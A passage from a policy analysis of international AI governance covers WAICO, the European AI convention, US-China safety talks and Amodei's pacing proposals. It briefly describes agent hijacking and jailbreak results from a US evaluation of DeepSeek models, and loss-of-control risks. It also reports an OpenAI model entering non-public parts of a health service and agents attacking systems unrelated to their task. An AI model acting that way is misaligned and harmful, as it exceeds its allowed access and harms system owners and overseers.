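Guey and colleagues classified four of the bodies as screening members by their values: the European convention, the network of AI safety institutes, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The Global Partnership, which began in 2020, defines itself by human rights and its members' shared democratic values. The Hiroshima Process, which produced the G7's voluntary code for AI developers in 2023, refers to the same ideals. All four have negative scores. The OECD's AI principles also have a negative score. They refer to human rights and democracy too, but Guey and colleagues classified them as selecting members by capability.

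The four bodies open to every state score zero or above. Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative it grew out of combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a position that no existing organisation holds.

The pattern is plausible, but the index exaggerates it. Three principles can raise the score and only two can lower it, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all and based on human rights, also scores +1, and the Chinese initiative scores +1.5. Moving the boundary of WAICO's empty corner of the map half a point to the left would put another entry in it.

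The index also adds rights and safety together. An agreement only about safety could score the same as one only about rights, so the index can't show whether the two subjects need to go together. The Bletchley declaration, which China signed, scores −1, the same as the Global Partnership. A text can evidently lean towards rights and safety without a values test for its signatories.

Guey and colleagues chose their small sample by hand to represent four blocs. They report no test of whether independent coders would give the same scores. They had to score WAICO from founding statements because it was still only a proposal in June 2026, while several of the Western bodies had detailed legal texts. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That doesn't make their results wrong, and they have published their data, but outside coders should repeat the scoring.

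They also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political condition on members, and share few members with the Global Partnership. The first two have held so far. The third has mostly held, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are among the countries in both. These were fairly safe predictions, since China had already described the organisation as a service to developing countries.

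### What a values test secures

A values test could improve members' behaviour, give them a common language or keep some governments out. Existing tests have done the most to provide a common language and the least to improve behaviour.

The European convention requires parties to meet regularly and to report on what they have done, but it has no court of its own and leaves disputes mainly to negotiation. Individuals can't sue under it at the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on a different treaty. Any force its duties have comes from domestic law. In the EU, for example, regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, and could do so even if the convention did not exist.

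Georgia shows that a test of values which a government passes once, when it signs, does not restrain what it does afterwards. Georgia signed the convention the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, a few months after its parliament passed a law against "foreign influence" that targeted independent media and civic groups. Police later beat people protesting against the government's decision to put off talks on joining the EU. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Georgia also signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Joining WAICO breaks no promise in the convention.

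Shared wording makes it easier for regulators and courts in different countries to talk about the same thing. The convention and the AI Act, for example, both define an AI system in much the same way as the OECD does. Citizens can also quote a government's promises back to it, as dissidents did after the Helsinki Accords. But a statement of values doesn't exclude anyone if governments can sign it without having to change anything. In 2019 the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. These included respect for human rights and "democratic values", but none of those three governments changed its political system as a result.

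A state that did not help negotiate the European convention can join only if it is invited, and the existing parties must agree unanimously to invite it. Engadget's report that any country could join if it committed to comply is therefore only partly right. A single party could keep China out even if China promised full compliance. The Council of Europe's *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, a Romanian translation of the convention, refers in its preamble to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values. The treaty sets no criteria for deciding which states share them, so the decision would be political.

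Excluding a rival state over its political values protects the founders' wording and denies the rival the standing that membership brings. Those benefits may justify exclusion from a rights treaty. An agreement on dangerous models would lose more by it, because the excluded state's developers would remain outside the rules.

### States that want access first

Many governments care less about either set of political terms than about getting chips, skills and a say. Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies they coded made development a central aim, and six gave it no weight. The African Union's AI strategy and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies both made it central.

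From this point of view, both treaties come with unwelcome terms. The European convention would oblige a poor country to set up complaint procedures and risk assessments, but would give it no computing power. WAICO has no values test and offers training and technology, but members could become dependent on Chinese suppliers and lose their choice of technology. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards.

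India and Nigeria have not signed the convention and are not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. This doesn't prove that they reject both, since they may be waiting to see what each offers. Others are hedging, such as Kenya, which belongs to both the network of AI safety institutes and WAICO. It can learn testing methods from the network and seek training from WAICO.

The alternative with the widest appeal is the United Nations, where no state has to pass a test or accept a host country's leadership. António Guterres made the case for it at WAICO's own launch, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, both open to participants from every region. They give poorer states a voice,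 but neither can supply chips or order a developer to stop a training run. The governments that could do so have kept those powers.

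## Can safety be agreed separately from disputes about values?

Governments can agree that a danger exists without agreeing about human rights or how to run a country. Chinese and Western officials already describe several AI dangers in very similar terms. Values are harder to keep out when governments choose tests, share monitoring data or build a system together, because they must then decide what an AI may say and whom it should obey.

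### What each side means by AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese document on AI safety may cover accidents, hacking and threats to the political order under one heading.

China's most complete official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee TC260 published in September 2024 and expanded a year later. TC260 also wrote a more detailed standard for services offered to the public, such as chatbots. The table compares these two documents with the EU's code of practice for the most capable models (2025), California's frontier AI law (2025) and the Council of Europe convention.

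| Danger | Chinese documents | Western documents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might copy itself, gather outside resources and try to seize control from people | The EU code names it as one of four risks developers should assess |
| Biological weapons | AI could help non-experts design and make them | Californian law covers models that give expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | AI could find and exploit software flaws automatically | The EU code and Californian law both cover them |
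| Political content | Services must not incite subversion or damage the country's image | The EU code covers large-scale manipulation; the convention protects people's ability to form opinions |

The two sides could probably write a joint text on loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks fairly easily. They want opposite things on political content, because the Chinese standard shields the government from criticism and the convention protects citizens' ability to criticise their own governments.

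The Chinese documents also differ in force. The framework, which covers loss of control and weapons, is only guidance, whereas regulators use the service standard to judge whether a company may release a chatbot to the public. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", and requires developers to have at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden subjects and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. None of the 31 risks concerns biological weapons or an AI that escapes control. Chinese developers have therefore had a strong legal reason to work on political content and a much weaker one to work on the dangers a safety agreement would cover.

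That may be changing. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that China's early AI rules were meant to protect its existing controls on information. Regulators have since used the same tools, such as compulsory registration and testing, to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin writing safeguards for AI agents. A testing system built for censorship could presumably also check whether AI models give help with weapons.

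Both governments want AI to stay under human control, but they may disagree about which humans should control it. If a model refused a police order to identify protesters, a Chinese official might call that a loss of control, while many people elsewhere would call it good design. The parties can set this disagreement aside as long as they are discussing an AI that obeys nobody, but not if the agreement also covers an AI that obeys some people and not others.

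Democracies have political requirements for AI too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, so it is much milder than the Chinese rules. But it means American negotiators would also arrive with a government view of how a model should talk about politics.

### Security and politics in one evaluation

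The US government has tested Chinese models for security and for politics in the same study. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

One security test measured agent hijacking, in which an AI agent reading email or web pages follows an attacker's hidden instructions instead of its user's. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those using the American models. Another test used jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's training to refuse it. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of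 openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The White House's AI Action Plan had told officials to test Chinese models for Party talking points and censorship.

The hijacking test and the political test are easy to separate in principle, since each has its own questions and score. A Chinese regulator has as much reason as an American one to worry about agents that give away passwords, but would score many of the political answers the opposite way from CAISI. Two governments could therefore share the hijacking test and leave the political one to each country.

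The jailbreaking test is harder to share because, although its method is neutral, someone has to decide which requests are malicious. Both governments would include a request for help with a nerve agent, but only China's would include a request for a history of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Negotiators could agree on a short list of requests that both consider malicious. But training a model to resist jailbreaks in general would also make its political censorship harder to get round. If DeepSeek cut the share of malicious requests it answers when jailbroken from 94% to 8%, people everywhere would be safer from criminals, but some Chinese users would lose a way to ask forbidden questions.

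Open weights weaken both effects. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Anyone with similar skills could remove an open model's refusal to help with weapons.

The way the US government presented the evaluation would make a joint version difficult. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese officials could fairly see that as a sales pitch for American models, even though the security results don't depend on his claim. A shared testing programme would need to publish security scores without judging the country that made the model.

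### Tools that can be turned to other uses

An agreement also needs ways to check compliance, and some of these would give governments information they could use for spying or repression.

Chip tracking has already caused a dispute. In May 2025 American legislators introduced bills to make exported AI chips report their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away. That is often enough to show roughly which region the chip is in, without revealing what it is computing. Even so, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials had some reason to worry, because a channel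 used to request a chip's location might also be used to shut it down.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors who enter a data centre to measure its computing power could also learn about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems. There is also a risk if rivals design the checking equipment together, because one of them could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance.

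Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly fix in advance what a device measures and how precisely. Devices that don't depend on the design of a particular chip might also avoid exposing some hardware secrets.

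These precautions protect states from each other, but they don't protect citizens from their own state. The danger to citizens comes mainly from monitoring how people use models. A company that wants to catch someone designing a pathogen has to screen conversations and may need to know its customers' names. A government could use the same system to find dissidents.

Monitoring can be used for political surveillance or to detect it. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool sent Chinese security services reports on protests in the West. OpenAI discovered the project by examining its own users' activity.

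Checks on hardware are easier to separate from disputes about rights than checks on use, because a count of chips or a record of how much computing a training run took contains almost nothing about individuals. If an agreement needed to cover misuse, its members could report the number and type of serious cases and leave names and conversations with the company. An authoritarian government could still demand those records under its own law, but the agreement wouldn't have required anyone to collect them for that government.

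### Forbidding something and building something

Two governments can forbid the same thing for different reasons. One might ban AI systems that copy themselves without permission because such systems could harm the public, and the other because they could escape the ruling party's control. The rule works for both as long as they agree on what counts as copying and how to check for it.

A joint project to build advanced AI requires many more decisions. The partners have to choose what the system will refuse to do, whose orders take priority and who may use it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a technical reason they can't postpone these choices. Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method works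 equally well whether the raters prefer freedom and equality or Party ideology, and someone has to choose the raters and write their instructions.

Suppose American and Chinese engineers built such a system together and a user asked it whether Taiwan is a country. They could train it to avoid the question, but that would also be a political choice, and they would face thousands more like it. They could let each government adjust its own copy, but then they would have shared the most dangerous part of the technology without settling their disagreement about its purpose.

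Rivals have built complicated things together. Bucknall and colleagues mention the International Space Station, whose partners include the United States and Russia, and ITER, a multinational fusion power project. But an AI system, unlike a space station, answers questions and can favor one side of a dispute. Each station partner has also kept legal authority over its own modules. A joint AI project could imitate the station by building only tools, such as software for testing models or a computing cluster for safety research. The partners would still have to agree on who may use the tools, but that is easier than agreeing on how an AI should treat its users.

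Prohibitions can also raise political disputes, especially when they are broad. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, began as a Russian proposal. Its members must help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Human rights groups objected that some governments punish criticism this severely. The convention lets a country refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for political opinions, but a government sympathetic to that aim could still comply.

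An AI agreement that banned "harmful use" would run into the same problem. The problem would be much smaller with a ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon, and smaller still with a numerical limit on training compute. But a narrow rule can leave out dangers that negotiators didn't foresee, so they would give up some protection to keep politics out.

### What rivals could safely work on

Bucknall and colleagues looked for kinds of technical safety work that rival states could share. They use *coordination* to mean pursuing a common aim separately, as the ministers who signed the Seoul statement did, and *collaboration* to mean working together, as British and American safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model. They call both *cooperation*.

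They asked whether working together would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. They then considered four areas of work.

| Area | Example | Main risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Exposed hardware secrets, hidden backdoors | Well suited |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Governments bending standards to their own interests | Well suited |
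| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | A partner using it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Test methods that also improve a model | Harder |

Verification research did well because it mostly confirms facts the developer already knows, such as the size of a training run, and so is unlikely to improve models. Protocols did well because they put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Evaluations are harder because testers need techniques that bring out a model's best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some models.

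Bucknall and colleagues didn't give numerical scores or try to measure how useful each kind of work would be, so "well suited" means only that the risks look manageable. Verification research, for instance, reduces danger only if governments later agree to something worth verifying. None of the four criteria covers whether the partners share political values. That question comes up mainly under protocols, the area that depends least on technical secrets. The researchers acknowledge that protocols could become more politicised than the other work, which could lower their scientific quality.

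RAND is more cautious about technical work of any kind. Besides feedback training, it cites tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train the model to be better at them. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers because they have fewer chips.

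Making a technology safer can also encourage people to take more risks with it. In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials later held back similar help from Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. In the same way, China's armed forces might use AI in more dangerous settings if it were somewhat more reliable. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

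It therefore recommends starting with topics such as risk management, thresholds for dangerous abilities and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of the AI regulations China had in January 2025 required some form of reporting.

Sheehan went further in July 2026, when he proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each make their AI safer for their own reasons and tell each other enough to do it better. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. He thinks ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most useful things to share. If sharing these methods proved too risky, the two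 sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

The three proposals disagree most about Sheehan's first choice, which is the kind of exchange that Bucknall and colleagues found harder and RAND would avoid. Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to begin. Bucknall and colleagues and RAND both support work on it, and Sheehan wants each country to learn from how the other regulates AI, which could include its reporting rules. The case for sharing tests for dangerous abilities depends on how far ahead the United States is. If Chinese developers already have equally good tests, sharing would give little away, but there would also be less to gain.

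Working in parallel avoids almost every dispute about values because neither country has to accept the other's rules. It also has no depth in the sense Downs and colleagues use, since each side does only what it already considers worthwhile. Sheehan answers that better information could change what a government considers worthwhile. Officials who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none. A conversation can show whether the rival's experts have thought seriously about a danger, though it can't prove that the rival will act on it. Sheehan accepts that this may not be enough.

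He also insists that the talks must not be used to trade safety measures for looser chip export controls. In his view, a government that treats safety as a concession will do the safety work half-heartedly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments planned more talks but held none before Biden left office.

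The statement Biden and Xi made that November on human control of nuclear weapons is the best-documented understanding on AI between the two countries, because both governments published it in closely matching words. The published sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, though Bucknall and colleagues describe the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It leaves either country free to use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on that advice. Neither country can check the other's compliance.

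At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new government talks on AI. These were the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) that the talks took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations. This was convenient for officials who were already meeting, but it put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, where Sheehan's warning about bargaining is hardest to follow.

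Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular AI dialogue along with the AI incident channel. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The two sides described the AI dialogue differently, starting with its name. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the subject artificial intelligence. The White House called it "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

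| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | Unwritten or unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use (November 2024) | Humans control the decision | Closely matching words | AI's role in warning and advice; any checks |
| Dialogue (September 2026) | Safety testing and human authority on the expected agenda | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | An agreed agenda |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Swift notice of serious incidents involving either side's models | A channel for AI-related incidents | Who staffs it, what counts and what follows |
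| Military decisions (November 2026) | Humans always involved | AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions | A joint text; which decisions it covers |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run the incident channel, which incidents would count or what either government should do after a warning. The article also describes an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026 in which, according to the company, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government computer, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could prevent that, but only if American officials considered the incident serious enough to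 report and Chinese officials believed them.

Xinhua announced in September that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

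Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December no public report had confirmed that the November round took place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an online event due to take place four days after the leaders met, was to discuss how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward.

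The November understanding on military AI rests mainly on Bessent's description, which he gave in two versions. In a television interview reported by Reuters, he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, while the second might let the drone choose alone. Even a human who is "involved" might only approve a list of targets that software had drawn up.

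The Chinese account leaves the question open. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The text presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

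*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chip exports were still in dispute. The United States had tightened its restrictions just before the meeting. Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

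The United States and China reached understandings on AI safety in 2024 and again in 2026 despite their disputes over chips and human rights. But these understandings required very little of either government, so neither had much to gain by blocking them over another dispute. Limits on training or visits by inspectors would be worth far more, and a government could demand far more in return. According to the Shenzhen readout, Xi also told Trump to avoid "major disruptions" over Taiwan. China had already broken off nuclear talks over arms sales to the island, and it could do the same with AI talks.

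### How China received calls for a slowdown

Proposals to slow frontier AI are a harder test, because both countries would have to give something up. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) examines Chinese reactions to an essay that Amodei published on 12 September 2026. He called for "pacing" the frontier (deliberately slowing the development of more capable models) and for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

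A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Editorials in Global Times and China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back and then use the American lead to write global rules without China. They also accused American AI companies of exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify heavy spending and keep out competitors at home.

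Sheehan and Zhuang found that these replies dealt only briefly with pacing and were mostly attacks on the way Amodei and other Americans talk about China. The researchers think this was predictable, since the Party will always answer an attack on itself before considering a technical proposal that comes with it.

The timing supports them. In June and July, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had all said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not comment officially. Beijing responded harshly only when an essay combined the idea with criticism of the Party.

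However, Amodei's essay also recommended policies that would hurt Chinese companies. Beijing would have had good reason to object to tighter chip controls even if he had proposed them politely. The comparison with the summer therefore can't show how much of the anger was about his description of China and how much was about the chips. The difference matters to an American negotiator because changing the language has no downside, while giving up export controls could reduce the United States' lead.

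Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Some Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was practical, as sceptics in the United States did. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told the researchers they were increasingly concerned about the dangers of frontier models and interested in pacing as one response. These private remarks are weak evidence of what the leadership would accept, and the researchers stress that the wider community has not embraced pacing.

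Suspicion of American motives went beyond this essay. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). Her call is compatible with an agreement limited to safety, but it commits China to nothing. A better test of whether safety can be agreed separately would be an official American proposal for both countries to slow down on equal terms, with no comment on the Party's character. Beijing would then have to respond to the idea itself.

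## Should democracies agree first and admit others later?

Amodei's call for a slowdown is part of a larger plan. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and safety rules and admit other countries as they met its standards. This is the fullest recent case for starting with like-minded states. The plan works fairly well for countries that want chips and have modest ambitions in AI, but much less well for China, which could probably never pass one of the coalition's tests.

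### The case for starting with democracies

The argument for democracies agreeing first begins with the military power AI could bring. Amodei thinks AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose owner could set ten million of them to work on military strategy, ten million on drones and so on. A nation three years behind might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the argument that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. That is a fair question, since the current American lead is closer to seven months than to three years. But even a modest chance of being that badly outmatched would worry a defence ministry.

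Amodei also fears that AI could make repression permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains that this could happen because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This is good evidence that a government will use such tools, though not that a foreign coalition could make it stop.

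Democracies can act on these fears because their companies make nearly all the equipment, memory and advanced chips that frontier AI needs. This is the best-supported part of the case. The promise to admit others later depends on the least supported part, Amodei's expectation that the benefits of membership will draw in countries that don't share the founders' values.

### What members would share

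Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules. Amodei would like these to include outside testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government could block a model that failed. Members would also share cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and intelligence, and might align how they approve new medicines. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs.

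Downs and colleagues recommended the same order, but in their model a voting rule protects the early members' strict standard. Amodei doesn't say how the coalition would vote, so it's unclear what would stop later members from loosening the rules.

Two earlier plans also reward good regulation with chips. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed *Chips for Peace*, named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and work together to keep outsiders from undercutting either effort.

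Belfield proposed four institutions: national rules for frontier AI, an international agency to monitor them, a Secure Chips Agreement and the allied development partnership. The agency would certify each country's rules, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The chip agreement would start with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique identity. It would then add ownership records and random audits, and perhaps later require monitoring features built into the chips. Governments could apply the same principle at home by letting a company assemble a large cluster only if it accepted oversight.

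| Plan | Founders | Main reward | Safety duties | Test on repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies | Chips, defence, economic benefits | Common rules, ideally with outside testing and power to block models | Yes |
| Chips for Peace | United States and allies | Chips and other benefits of AI | Regulation of frontier AI at home | Not among the three main commitments |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States with certified rules | Right to import advanced chips | Regulation that an international agency certifies | No |

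The plans differ most in the last column. A dictatorship could qualify for Belfield's chip agreement by regulating its developers well, however it treated its critics. That compromises shared values somewhat, but it allows for China's developers to come under the rules. Amodei's coalition would protect its founders' norms better but would probably leave those developers out.

### How much time a lead can buy

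Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying its models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has done neither, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic worries that companies in a close race would skip safety work and that governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also thinks talks with China on safety would go best if the United States had a large lead.

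The history of arms control gives mixed support to the claim that weaker states are more willing to make a deal. Gorbachev made his largest concessions when the Soviet economy was falling behind. But the Soviet Union refused nuclear controls when it had no bomb and accepted limits once it had a large arsenal. A weaker state may refuse a deal that would make its weakness permanent.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained how democracies could use a lead to slow down. His plan has three steps, which may overlap:

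1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He was most worried by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

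The present lead is too short to allow a delay of a year or two. If China is seven months behind and continues at full speed while the democracies halve their pace, China would catch up after 14 months, by which time the democracies would have delayed their own progress by seven months. Whatever pace they chose, a seven-month lead would allow at most seven months of delay before China caught up. A delay of one or two years would use up the entire 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

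Amodei says the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. That would require Chinese developers to slow down too, or the United States to gain ground in some other way, and both could happen. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of *distillation attacks*, in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and then train their own models on those answers. If American companies released new models less often, there would be less to copy.

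Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States might be able to slow down now and still outpace China later. As AI takes over more AI research, the country with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments, and Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. He notes that this could fail if China pooled its chips when American companies could not, if export controls broke down, or if the United States accidentally slowed so much that it lost its lead.

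The uses that Amodei and Anthropic have in mind for a lead in AI also conflict. They want it to deter aggression, give democracies time to set norms, strengthen democracies' position in talks with China and allow developers to be careful. The first three require democracies to keep the lead, but developers must give up some of it to be more careful than their rivals.

### Anthropic's interest in the plan

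Anthropic would benefit from much of this. Tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its product, and a slowdown would tend to favour whichever company was ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

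The argument could still be right. Amodei is also asking for a law that could stop Anthropic from releasing its own models. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has just as strong an interest in the opposite policy. But claims that rest mainly on Anthropic's word, such as how much of the quality of Chinese models comes from copying, deserve more caution.

### What a newcomer would have to do

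To join Amodei's coalition, the United Arab Emirates would have to regulate frontier models in ways compatible with the founders' rules, secure its data centres and stop anyone from passing its chips on to China. The Emirati government could probably do all of this, and it wants chips badly enough to try.

The conditions on repression would be much harder to meet. Members would have to reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. Courts, lawmakers or some other lawful authority would have the power to restrain autonomous weapons. Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against people at home or buy personal data in bulk to monitor their citizens. Anyone facing a government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. An absolute monarchy could write these rules into law,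 but it has few institutions independent enough to enforce them.

Amodei does not say who would judge an application or what would happen if a member later broke its promises. The coalition would need to settle both questions before it admitted anyone. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no way to expel Russia, and Georgia signed the European AI convention shortly before police beat protesters there.

For China, the conditions would mean dismantling the surveillance system in Xinjiang and giving dissidents tools as good as those of the officials prosecuting them. The Communist Party treats control of information as essential to its rule and is unlikely to risk losing power for any supply of chips. The founders could set a weaker condition, such as a promise not to export surveillance systems. China might meet it, but most of the repression that worried the founders would continue.

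If China stays out, Amodei's fallback is for the coalition to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. The coalition's safety rules would then never apply to Chinese developers. The founders could accept this if danger rises roughly with compute, but not if it comes mainly from one careless Chinese developer. In that case, containment might delay a catastrophe, but the coalition's rules would do little to prevent one.

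In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supported American efforts to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the new incident hotline. China could therefore accept some safety measures without joining the coalition, but it would not get the reward that is supposed to persuade everyone else. The remaining incentives, its own safety and American restraint in return, may be enough for a hotline, but they would have to be much stronger to get China to limit training.

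### Verification and legitimacy

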